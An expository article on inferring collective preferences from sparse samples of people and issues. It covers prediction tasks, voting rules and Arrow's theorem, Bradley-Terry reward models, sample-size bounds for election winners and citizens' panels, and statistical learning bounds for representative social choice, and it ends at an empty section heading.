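# Learning collective preferences from a sample of people: when the results hold for new people and new issues

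## What does it mean to learn a collective preference from a sample of people?

A collective preference is a single choice, ranking or score that represents the preferences of many people. An election produces one by asking everybody the same question and counting the answers. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into group decisions, usually assumes a similar setup, with a fixed list of options, a fixed list of voters, and a complete preference from each voter.

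Many current uses lack everyone's complete preferences. An online consultation may gather hundreds of proposals, but each participant may be willing to judge only twenty. A company that trains a chatbot pays a limited number of raters to judge a tiny share of the answers the chatbot could give. In both cases, somebody fits a model or applies a voting procedure to the available judgements and treats the output as what a whole population would choose, even on questions nobody has answered. The population here is everyone whose preferences the result should reflect, including people who never took part. An issue is a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and an aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice, ranking or score.

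Whether we can soundly generalize from a sample to the population depends first on which judgements are missing. Suppose a town has six people and five issues. Four of the issues need a yes or a no. The fifth is how to use a vacant lot, and people rank three possible uses.

| | Bike lane | Sunday parking fee | Longer library hours | Vacant lot | Night bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | | | park > housing > market | |
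| Ben | | no | | park > housing > market | |
| Chloe | yes | | yes | park > housing > market | |
| Dev | no | | | housing > market > park | |
| Ema | | no | no | housing > market > park | |
| Farid | | | | | |

The town has not yet contacted Farid, and nobody has voted on the night bus. Of the thirty cells, eighteen are empty.

Real tables are often much emptier. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, assembled consultations from three online platforms. The largest, on the future of Europe, has 54,421 participants, 4,366 propositions and 892,273 votes, which fill about 0.4 per cent of the table. A German consultation on taxation with only 25 propositions is about 62 per cent full. The twelve conversations in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) come from Polis, a platform where participants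 agree or disagree with short statements. They vary just as widely, with twenty statements per voter covering 65 per cent of the shortest list and about 1 per cent of the longest. On Polis and similar platforms, participants also write the statements (*The New Mathematics of Democracy*, 2026), so new columns keep appearing during the vote.

### Four prediction tasks

Machine learning has a general theory of tables like this one, developed largely for problems such as predicting which drugs act on which proteins. In *A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression*, Stock, Pahikkala and colleagues (2018) distinguish four kinds of empty cell, depending on whether the row, the column, both or neither already contain data. Each kind needs its own test, and Viljanen, Airola and Pahikkala (2020) explain how to split the data for it in *Generalized vec trick for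 fast learning of pairwise kernel models*.

| Task | Example | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Missing votes | Ben on the bike lane | Scattered single votes |
| New people | Farid on the bike lane | Every vote by some people |
| New issues | Ana on the night bus | Every vote on some issues |
| New people on new issues | Farid on the night bus | Both of these, with the test on the cells where they cross |

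To predict Ben's vote on the bike lane, a model can use Ben's other votes and other people's votes on the bike lane. A standard method, matrix factorisation, gives each person and each issue a short list of numbers, adjusts the numbers until their products match the known votes, and multiplies them to fill the gaps. It needs no other information about Ben or the bike lane. The method can't predict Farid's votes or anyone's vote on the night bus, because neither Farid nor the night bus has any known votes to fit the numbers to. Those predictions require information beyond the votes, such as Farid's age or the wording of the night bus proposal. Viljanen and colleagues, summing up many earlier studies, describe predicting missing votes by known people on known issues as usually the easiest case, and predicting new people's votes on new issues as very challenging.

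A random split of the cells tests only the first task. Lequeu and colleagues put a random 70 per cent of votes into training and divide the rest between tuning and testing. In their European consultation, the average participant cast about 16 votes. The chance that all 16 fall outside the training part is roughly one in 200 million, so the test votes come almost entirely from people and propositions already in the training data. This split suits a platform that wants to fill gaps in a finished consultation, but it doesn't test predictions about Farid or the night bus. Stock and colleagues warn that confusing the cases leads people to pick the wrong model or to misjudge its generalisation error, the gap between how well a result fits the sample and how well it fits everyone. They note that a recommender system that works well for new users may do badly on new items.

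The difference can be large. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a model on answers from 68,846 respondents to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey, which has asked samples of Americans about their opinions since 1972. The model combines a language model's encoding of each question's text with learned numbers for each respondent and each year. When Kim and Lee hid a random tenth of the answers, the model scored a randomly chosen "agree" above a randomly chosen "disagree" 86.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they hid every answer to a tenth of the questions, the figure fell to 70.1 per cent.

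Accuracy fell further for the population's overall level of agreement, which is what a collective judgement needs. The model's estimates came within five percentage points of the survey's own figure 91.9 per cent of the time for the scattered answers, but only 17.5 per cent of the time for the hidden questions. Kim and Lee also ran an intermediate test, hiding a question for one year while keeping the answers from other years. The individual-level figure barely changed, at 86.2 per cent, and 73.6 per cent of the population estimates stayed within five points. Apparently it mattered a great deal whether anyone had ever answered the question. Newer language models have overtaken the ones in this experiment, and the gap may be narrower today, but a model still has only the wording to go on when a question has never been asked.

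In some experiments, the "new people" have already answered a few questions. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits its users into equal seen and unseen halves, then supplies a few labelled choices from each unseen user before the test. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does much the same. These users are an easier case than Farid in the table.

### Voting rules and Arrow's theorem

Suppose now that a column is full, or full enough. Something must still turn it into one answer. The standard rules, which Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, sets out alongside their uses in machine learning, give different results even on five ballots:

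- Majority vote settles a yes/no issue for the side with more votes. The bike lane passes, two to one.
- Plurality counts only first choices. The park wins the vacant lot, three to two.
- The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. Housing wins with 7 points, against 6 for the park and 2 for the market.
- A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in one-to-one majority contests. The park qualifies, since three of the five voters prefer it to housing and three prefer it to the market.

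A Condorcet winner does not always exist. Suppose Ana ranked the options park, housing, market, Ben ranked them housing, market, park, and Chloe ranked them market, park, housing. The park would then beat housing two to one, housing would beat the market two to one, and the market would beat the park two to one, so each option would lose to one of the others.

The problem is general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet four conditions together. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) lists these conditions. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to work for any combination of individual rankings. Pareto efficiency requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too. Non-dictatorship requires that no single person's ranking always becomes the group's.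 Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how people order those two.

The Borda count fails the last condition. In the vacant lot example, suppose Dev and Ema move the market from second place to last, so that they rank housing, park, market. Nobody has changed their mind about the park against housing, yet the park now has 8 points to housing's 7, and the winner has changed. Deciding every pair by majority vote would satisfy the condition, but it can produce the circle above, which leaves no ranking. With three or more options, every aggregation rule gives up at least one of the four conditions. With only two, majority vote meets them all, which is one reason yes/no issues are much easier to analyse.

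### From comparisons to scores

Ranking works for three uses of a vacant lot. It does not work for all the answers a chatbot might give, so developers usually show a rater two answers and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assigns each option $i$ a number $r_i$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

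Two options with equal scores are each chosen with a probability of 50 per cent, and an option that leads by one point is chosen with a probability of about 73 per cent. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Because the scores lie on a single line, the model cannot represent a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A reward model replaces the list of scores with a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a number. Given a prompt about bicycle repair, for instance, it might give a clear set of instructions 2.1 and a vague reply 0.4. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum, over all comparisons, of

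$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})}\right)$$

which shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead. Because the input is text, the network can score responses that no rater has judged, and developers rely on this. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe three separate leaps: to unseen responses, to unseen prompts, and from the sampled raters to a broader population of users. In the town's terms these are a new use for the vacant lot, a new column and a new row.

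Developers rarely build such a network from scratch. They usually fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data. Bose and colleagues describe a version that retrains only the final layer of an existing reward model. Developers then fine-tune the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### Three things a model can learn

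A method can try to learn the collective answer on each issue, the individual answers that are missing, or the procedure that turns everyone's answers on an issue into a collective answer.

Learning the collective answer directly means fitting one set of answers or scores to everyone's judgements. Qiu frames the task this way, using randomly drawn pairs of a person and an issue as data. The main practical use is training chatbots. Bose and colleagues observe that developers typically pool comparisons from many people to fit a single reward model for everyone. The resulting pooled model doesn't record who gave which judgement.

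Filling the cells means learning each person's preferences and then applying a fixed rule, such as Borda, to the predictions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) calls this virtual democracy. Procaccia (2019) and several co-authors used it for the food-donation service of 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, where models predict how the people involved would vote on where each donation should go. According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), the voters are a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, and the options include hundreds of organisations that can take the food. An advantage of keeping individuals separate is that anyone can inspect both the predicted votes and the rule. But a common shortcut averages the individual models into one before any vote, which brings the method close to a pooled model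 again.

Good individual predictions also do not guarantee a good collective result. Lequeu and colleagues give a small example in which a model predicts 75 per cent of the hidden votes correctly, yet a proposition's approval drops from 80 to 40 per cent because most of the errors are in the same direction.

Learning the voting rule itself is a different task, in which each training example is a whole election, with a set of ballots and the outcome that somebody considers right. The model has to produce outcomes for new ballots. The closest deployed system is probably Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. The Stanford chapter gives its formula, which models each rating using the rater's general generosity, the note's quality, and how well the note fits the rater's outlook. The system publishes a note if its estimated quality passes a fixed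 threshold. The rule is only partly learned, because the data determine how much a rating from a political ally counts but the designers set the threshold.

### Too little data, or the wrong target

The bike lane passed when only three votes were counted. If Ben, Ema and Farid all oppose it, the town as a whole rejects it four to two, and a larger sample would have shown this. Unrepresentative data are harder to fix than a small sample. If the town had gathered its votes at a cycling club, a thousand more votes from the same club would have made the wrong answer look more certain. The town would need to ask different people. Both problems are in the data, and counting everyone's vote would remove them.

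A model can also get a collective preference wrong when no data are missing. If the five people who ranked uses for the vacant lot are the entire population, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all fifteen of their pairwise preferences puts housing first, with a probability of about 58 per cent that a person prefers it to the park. In fact, 60 per cent of these people prefer the park. The model gives each option a single score, and housing's unanimous victory over the market lifts its score above that of the park, which two people rank last. A million people divided in the same proportions would produce the same scores. Halpern and colleagues give the general result that, with unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores.

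Whether this is an error depends on what the town wanted. Housing is nobody's last choice, so a council looking for broad acceptability might be content with it. A council that wanted the majority's choice would have to change the rule, because collecting more votes would not change the result.

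## How many people must be sampled to settle one question?

Suppose the town has grown to 100,000 people, and the council wants to find out whether a majority supports the bike lane without having to ask everyone. It picks residents at random, giving each the same chance of being chosen, and takes the majority answer among them. The number of people it needs to ask depends mostly on how evenly the town is split.

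The margin of victory is the smallest number of votes that would have to change for the winner to change. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, write it as a share $\varepsilon$ of all votes. Each changed vote narrows the lead by two, so a 55 to 45 result has a margin of 5 per cent, although the lead is ten points. Their winner-determination problem is to find how many randomly chosen votes are needed to name the population's winner with probability at least $1-\delta$, in any election whose margin is at least $\varepsilon$. They assume nothing else about how opinions are spread, so the only randomness is in the sampling.

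### Two options

Count each sampled person as 1 if they support the bike lane and 0 if they don't. If a share $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ of the population supports it, the average $\bar X$ of $k$ random answers should come out near $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. The sample gives the wrong answer only if the average falls short by at least $\varepsilon$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits the chance of this:

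$$P\left(\bar X \le \tfrac12\right) \le e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Halving the margin $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of people needed. If we allow a 5 per cent chance of error, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, and the formula gives about 600 people for a 55 to 45 split ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) and about 3,750 for a 52 to 48 split ($\varepsilon = 0.02$).

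A pollster would sample fewer people than Hoeffding's inequality requires, because the inequality has to hold for every sample size and for any quantity confined to the same range. For yes/no answers and samples in the hundreds, the sample share closely follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$, where $p$ is the true share. One draw in twenty falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the council needs $k \approx 1.645^2\,p(1-p)/\varepsilon^2$. That is about 270 people at 55 to 45 and about 1,690 at 52 to 48, less than half the Hoeffding figures.

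A sample of 600 people is enough, but nobody has shown that 600 are necessary. That would take a separate proof that no method could manage with fewer. Dey, Kar and Sanyal (2022), in *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections*, give a lower bound with explicit constants. For a 55 to 45 split and a 1 per cent chance of error, their formula shows that every method needs at least 95 people. Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 920 are enough, and the normal approximation puts the real figure for a simple majority count near 540. With a 5 per cent chance of error, their formula gives a negative number, so it provides no useful lower bound. But both the upper and the lower bound grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so every method needs many more people when the result is close.

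None of these formulas includes the number of residents. A randomly drawn person supports the lane with a probability of 55 per cent whether the population is ten thousand or a hundred million, and the reliability of the sample depends on that probability and the number of draws. Hoeffding's inequality allows the same person to be drawn twice, but Robert Serfling proved in 1974 that the bound also holds when each person can be drawn only once. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) applies his result to citizens' panels. Population size matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the population, and then a smaller sample is enough. In a town of 1,000, about 210 people are needed instead of the 270 above.

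### Near-ties

All of this depends on the margin being a fixed percentage. Suppose a million people split 500,001 to 499,999. The Hoeffding formula then gives about 1.5 trillion draws, far more than the number of voters. Even if only two ballots, chosen at random, were left uncounted, both would come from the winning side about a quarter of the time, and the count would end in a tie. Bhattacharyya and Dey point out that if a single vote can change the winner, the only safe course is to count every vote.

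With more than two options, near-ties can be even worse. Micha and Shah (2020), in *Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?*, drop the assumption of a margin and construct elections in which the Borda count on a sample never gives the right winner outright, even with only one ballot missing. Their construction works with as few as five voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | park > housing > market > garden |
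| 2 | garden > market > housing > park |
| 1 | housing > park > garden > market |

Housing wins with 9 points to the park's 8, but removing any one of the five ballots leaves housing tied with at least one other option. The same is true for any odd number of voters split as evenly as possible between the first two rankings.

These elections are designed to be fragile. Micha and Shah also simulated electorates of 1,000 people ranking five options and tried to predict the complete collective ranking, which is harder than predicting the winner. When the ballots were noisy copies of one shared ranking, 30 of them were enough for at least 98 per cent accuracy under every rule tested. When all rankings were equally likely, the electorate was full of near-ties, and 30 ballots gave no more than 4 per cent accuracy under any rule.

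The council doesn't know the margin before it samples. Dey and Narahari (2015) estimate the margin from sampled votes in *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling*. If the council asks 600 people and 310 support the lane, it has mostly learned that the vote is close and that it needs a larger sample or a full count. It also needs to choose people at random, because a selection process that favours some people can shift the result by as much as the margin, even without any chance error.

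### More options and other rules

Bhattacharyya and Dey work out how the required sample size grows with the number of options, $m$, for most common voting rules. Their bounds below leave out constant factors, so they don't give the actual number of people to invite. Entries in the last column that omit $\delta$ treat it as fixed.

| Rule | Who wins | Enough voters | Proved necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
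| Plurality | The option with the most first choices | $\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Approval | The option most people approve of, when each can approve several | $\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{\log m}{\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Borda | The option with the most points from rankings | $\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{\log m}{\varepsilon^2}$ |
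| Maximin | The option that does best in its worst one-to-one contest | $\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{\log m}{\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Copeland | The option that wins the most one-to-one contests | $\frac{\log^3(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{\log m}{\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Single transferable vote | The last option left after repeatedly dropping the one with the fewest first choices and moving its ballots to their next choice | $\frac{m^2(m+\log(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$ |

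Approval voting shows where the extra $\log m$ comes from. A margin of $\varepsilon$ means the winner's approval share is at least $\varepsilon$ ahead of every rival's. The sample therefore picks the right winner if its estimate of every option's share is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true share. For one option, the chance of a larger error is at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2k/2}$. With $m$ options, the chance of a larger error on at least one of them is at most $2me^{-\varepsilon^2k/2}$. The council can bring this down to $\delta$ by sampling $\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$ people. With a 5 per cent margin and a 5 per cent chance of error, that is about 4,800 people for 10 options, 6,600 for 100 and 8,500 for 1,000. Using one sample to decide many separate issues increases the chance of error in a similar way.

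Under plurality voting, the sample needed doesn't grow with the number of options, $m$, because first choices add up to 100 per cent. A thousand options can't all be popular, and one with a tenth of a per cent of first choices has almost no chance of looking like the winner. Under approval voting, a thousand options could each have the support of nearly half the population, and any of them might come out ahead in the sample by chance. For plurality, Dey and colleagues give a sample size of $\frac{3}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$, about 4,400 people in the same conditions. In the intermediate case, each person names exactly $r$ favourites, and the sample needed grows with $\log r$ instead of $\log m$.

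For approval, Borda and maximin, the number of ballots needed must grow with the number of options, $m$. Bhattacharyya and Dey prove this by constructing $m$ electorates that are almost indistinguishable but each have a different winner. In their Borda example, every ranking is about equally common, except that one option appears in the top half slightly more often than the others. Any procedure that finds the winner also identifies which electorate the ballots came from, and this takes on the order of $\log m/\varepsilon^2$ ballots.

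Copeland's upper bound is larger because an election with a margin of $\varepsilon$ can depend on one-to-one contests whose margins are smaller by a factor of about $\log m$. Measuring these contests precisely enough multiplies the sample by $\log^2 m$, and the number of contests contributes a third factor of $\log m$. Whether Copeland needs this many ballots is an open question, since the proved minimum has only one factor of $\log m$.

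The gap is much wider for single transferable vote, also known as ranked choice voting. Its result depends on the order of elimination, so the proof must ensure that first-choice counts are accurate for every possible set of surviving options, of which there are about $2^m$. Each count must be accurate to within about $\varepsilon/m$, because small errors can add up over the rounds. This gives an upper bound that grows roughly as the cube of the number of options. The proved minimum, however, comes from the two-option case and doesn't grow with $m$, so the table doesn't show that this rule needs vastly more voters than Borda.

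In *Sampling Winners in Ranked Choice Voting*, Iceland, Kahng and Saber (2024) got encouraging results when they sampled ballots from 275 real elections with between 143 and 39,401 votes. Accuracy rose with sample size on average, and applying ranked choice voting to the sample was generally among the best ways to predict its result on the full set of ballots. The exceptions tended to be elections with small margins. The paper also constructs arbitrarily large elections in which leaving out any one ballot changes the winner.

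Districts increase the number of votes needed more than extra options do. If the overall winner is whoever carries the most districts, as in many parliamentary systems, a sample has to include enough districts and enough voters within each. Each requirement contributes a factor of about $1/\varepsilon^2$. Dey and colleagues find that roughly $1/\varepsilon^4$ votes are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method that samples districts and then voters within them can do substantially better. At a 5 per cent margin, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 400 and $1/\varepsilon^4$ is 160,000.

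### How bad is a wrong choice?

The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 100 randomly selected citizens. By the normal approximation, a random group that size can settle a yes/no question with a 5 per cent chance of error only if the population splits about 58 to 42 or more unevenly. This standard treats every wrong winner as an equal failure, but picking the wrong option may do little harm if the population is almost indifferent between the two.

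Metric distortion measures how much worse a panel's choice can be than the best option for the whole population. It places people and options in a space where the distance between a person and an option is how much that person dislikes the option. Distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. An option's social cost is its total distance from everyone in the population. Caragiannis and colleagues assume that a panel picks the option with the smallest total distance from its own members. They then divide the expected social cost of that choice by the lowest social cost of any option. The distortion of a method of selecting panels is the largest value this ratio can take over all arrangements of people and options. A distortion of 1 means that the panel always picks an option with the lowest social cost.

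In one example, ten people face three options with social costs of 39, 49 and 101. A random panel of two picks the best option 40 per cent of the time, the middle one 22 per cent and the worst one 38 per cent. The expected cost is about 64.6, or 1.66 times the minimum.

Their first result covers any method that gives each of $n$ people the same chance of a place on a panel of $k$. Its distortion is at most $3 - 2k/n$, which is below 3 even for a panel of one. The proof compares the panel's choice with the population's best option. The panel members' total distance from their choice is no greater than their total distance from the best option. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two options is therefore at most twice the panel's average distance from the best option. Replacing the best option with the panel's choice increases the distance for each of the $n-k$ people outside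 the panel by at most this amount. Because everyone has the same chance of selection, the panel's expected average distance from the best option equals the population's average. The expected total distance is therefore at most $1 + 2(n-k)/n = 3 - 2k/n$ times the minimum.

A distortion of 3 is still a poor guarantee, and the examples that reach it need more options than there are possible panels. With a fixed number of options and panels drawn uniformly at random, Caragiannis and colleagues show that the expected cost comes within a factor of $1+\eta$ of the minimum once the panel size is of order

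$$\frac{1}{\eta^2}\ln\frac{m}{\eta}$$

The required sample size again does not depend on the population size, and this time it does not depend on the margin of victory either. The margin doesn't matter by this measure because when two options have nearly the same social cost, choosing the wrong one barely raises the total.

The constants are large, however. For three options and a cost within 20 per cent of the minimum, the proof requires about 2,400 people. The matching lower bound, which applies to every selection method, assumes more than ten million options. With that many options and a cost within about 3 per cent of the minimum, the proofs show that a panel of 50 is too small and one of 276,000 is large enough. The proofs establish how the required panel size grows, but they help little in choosing between a panel of 100 and one of 500.

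A selection method that does well on average can still produce a panel that chooses badly. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 are at distance 0 from option A and 1 from option B, and everyone else is the other way round. A random panel of 100 could consist of those 100 people, who would choose A, even though its total distance from the townspeople is 99 times B's. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a method called Fair Greedy Capture limits how bad the choice can be. It finds the tightest cluster of about $n/k$ people (the population divided by the panel size), picks one of them at random for the panel, sets the whole cluster aside and repeats. Everyone has the same chance of selection, and for panels of three or more, the total distance for any possible panel's choice is at most 127 times the minimum. This bound may well be far from the best possible, but it doesn't grow with the population.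 However, the organisers must know where everyone stands before they choose the panel.

The experiments used survey data on 32,561 Americans and 2,498 Austrians. Average distortion fell quickly towards 1 as panels grew to 40 people. Fair Greedy Capture did consistently better than a uniform draw, which still produced some bad panels. But Caragiannis and colleagues calculated the distances from characteristics such as sex and education, and used the survey respondents themselves as the options. The results therefore show how well small panels cover a demographic spread, but not how closely a panel's views on a policy would match the population's.

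The assumption that a panel finds its own best option is also demanding, because members may run out of time or bargain strategically. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption for dividing a budget among projects, which can be done in infinitely many ways. If a large enough panel chooses a split whose cost to its members is within some factor of their minimum, the expected cost to the population is within the same factor of the population's minimum, plus a small sampling error. The panel has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of projects, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that this can't be avoided. With a fixed list of options, multiplying the number of options by ten adds only a modest number of people.

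## When does a decision fitted to some people and some issues hold for the rest?

The sample sizes in the previous section apply when everyone in the sample answers the same question. The council's job is harder if it wants an answer for every issue in the town's table, but most people have voted on only a few issues and some issues have no votes at all. Qiu treated this as a problem in statistical learning theory, which studies when a model fitted to examples will also fit new ones.

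### Representative social choice

Qiu's framework, representative social choice, starts with a collection of issues, which may be infinite. Each issue has a probability that represents both its importance and its chance of being drawn for the sample. The population is a distribution over people, and every person has a preference on every issue, even if no one has asked for it. The sample consists of individual-issue pairs. For each pair, the council draws an issue according to the probabilities, draws a person at random, and records that person's preference on that issue. It draws both again for the next pair.

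A profile gives one collective decision for each issue. The council chooses from a limited set of candidate profiles, because some combinations of decisions may be impossible. For example, the town might be able to afford the bike lane or the night bus but not both. For a language model, the candidates are all the patterns of behaviour that training could produce. A mechanism is any procedure that takes the sampled pairs and returns one of the candidates.

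When every issue is yes/no, a natural mechanism returns the candidate that agrees with the most sampled votes. Qiu calls this majority vote, although it can overrule a majority on a single issue. Suppose the bike lane and the night bus have equal numbers of sampled votes, and the lane has 60 per cent support while the bus has 70 per cent. If the town can't afford both, the mechanism approves the bus and rejects the lane. This decision agrees with 55 per cent of the votes across both issues.

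A profile's population utility is the probability that it agrees with a randomly drawn person on a randomly drawn issue. The council sees only the share of sampled votes that the profile agrees with. The generalisation error is the difference between that share and the population utility.

### Why the best fit looks too good

If the council chooses a profile before seeing any votes, Hoeffding's inequality limits this gap, as it does for a single yes/no question. The inequality doesn't apply to the profile that scores highest in the sample, because the council used that same sample to choose it.

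Suppose there are 50 yes/no issues, every profile of answers is a candidate, and the population splits exactly in half on each issue. Every profile then has a population utility of 50 per cent, so any higher agreement with a sample of votes is due to chance. With one vote per issue, the best-fitting profile copies the votes and agrees with all of them. On average, it agrees with 75 per cent of the votes when there are two per issue, 62 per cent when there are ten, and 54 per cent when there are a hundred.

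A bound that covers all the candidates at once solves this problem, as it did for the options in approval voting. If the sample measures every candidate's utility to within $\varepsilon$, it does so for the winner too. With $K$ candidates and $n$ independent pairs, the chance that at least one candidate has a larger gap is at most $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

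At $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the number of pairs needed is about 740 for a single profile fixed in advance, 2,120 for a list of 1,000 candidates, and 7,670 for all $2^{50}$ profiles (more than a quadrillion) on 50 yes/no issues. This number again grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the evenly split example, 7,670 pairs would give about 153 votes per issue, and the winner's score would be about three points too high on average, while the bound allows five.

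The mechanism's choice is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the best candidate, since its score may be too high by up to $\varepsilon$ and the best candidate's too low by up to $\varepsilon$. Here $2\varepsilon$ is ten percentage points, averaged over issues. If the 50 issues are equally important, each is worth two points, so the guarantee alone does not rule out wrong answers on five issues about which the whole population agrees. A council that needs every answer to be right has to sample each issue separately.

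### VC dimension

Counting candidates doesn't work when there are infinitely many. Suppose each candidate profile approves every project that costs less than some cutoff. There are infinitely many cutoffs, but the profiles aren't very flexible. Given two projects with different costs, a profile can approve both, neither, or only the cheaper one, but it can't approve only the more expensive one.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of issues on which the candidates include every possible combination of answers. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1. If the candidates instead approve everything between a lower and an upper limit, the VC dimension is 2, because no such candidate can approve the cheapest and the most expensive of three projects while rejecting the one in between. The set of all profiles on 50 yes/no issues has a VC dimension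 of 50.

A set of $K$ candidates has a VC dimension of at most $\log_2 K$, since $d$ issues have $2^d$ combinations of answers and each combination needs its own candidate. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) applies this bound to choosing replacements for assembly members who drop out.

Qiu's binary generalisation bound covers all candidates at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's agreement with the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of its population utility if the number of pairs $|S|$ satisfies

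$$|S| \ge \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})\left(\log \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C}) + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of candidates and $c$ is an unspecified constant. The proof relies on the fact that inflexible candidates can give only a few different sets of answers to the sampled issues. On a thousand projects with different costs, cutoffs can produce only 1,001 sets of answers out of $2^{1000}$, so for this sample the infinite set of candidates behaves like a list of 1,001.

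This generality comes with a large constant. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026), which looks for a random choice among options that as few people as possible would reject, uses a version of the bound with explicit numbers. For all profiles on 50 yes/no issues, that version would require about two million pairs, while counting the candidates gives a bound of 7,670. Counting is usually better when the list of candidates is finite.

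The VC dimension also explains how votes on some issues can settle others. If every combination of answers is a candidate, votes on 49 issues give no information about the fiftieth. The bound still holds, but only because an issue that never came up in a large sample probably carries little weight. If there are also infinitely many issues, the VC dimension is infinite and the bound gives no sample size. If the candidates are cutoffs, votes on thirty projects help locate the best cutoff, which then gives an answer for an unseen project. Any answer on an unseen issue therefore comes from the restriction on the candidates, and that restriction can be a bad one. If everyone wants an expensive hospital and nobody wants a cheap statue, no cutoff gets both right, and the result is guaranteed only to be close to the best cutoff.

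### Rankings and Rademacher complexity

With three or more options per issue, a vote can partly agree with a profile. Qiu therefore uses scoring mechanisms, which score each candidate on how well its ranking matches the sampled person's ranking and return the candidate with the highest average score. The score could be the share of pairs of options that both rankings put in the same order. For the vacant lot, Ana's ranking was park, housing, market, so a candidate with that ranking scores 1 against hers. It scores 1/3 against Dev's ranking of housing, market, park, because the two agree only on putting housing above the market.

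Rademacher complexity extends the idea behind the VC dimension to scores. Toss a coin for each of the $n$ sampled pairs and write $\sigma_k = +1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. Multiply each candidate's score on each pair by that pair's sign, take the average over pairs, and find the candidate with the highest average. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of this maximum:

$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{C \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sigma_k\, s(o_k, C(i_k))\right]$$

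Here $o_k$ is the sampled ranking on issue $i_k$, $C(i_k)$ is the candidate's ranking, and $s$ is the score. Coin tosses contain no pattern to learn, so a high value means the candidates can fit noise. A single fixed candidate has complexity zero. If scores are 0 or 1 and the candidates are flexible enough to score 1 on exactly the pairs that came up heads, the complexity is one half.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) quotes the standard result for losses. For scores between 0 and 1, it means that with probability at least $1-\delta$, no candidate's population average falls short of its sample average by more than $2R_n + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. If the complexity $R_n$ is one half, this bound is greater than 1, which is no use to the council because the two averages can never differ by more than 1.

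An issue with $N$ options has $N!$ possible rankings, so $|\mathcal{I}|$ issues have $(N!)^{|\mathcal{I}|}$ candidate profiles. From this, Qiu derives a sufficient sample size of order $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(|\mathcal{I}|N\log N + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$. For 50 issues with three options each, the counting formula gives about 18,660 pairs at the same 5 per cent settings as before. Links between issues reduce the number of candidates, which can lower the required sample size. Qiu does not address the work of finding the best candidate in such a large set, or whether people would vote honestly.

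### Arrow's theorem for samples

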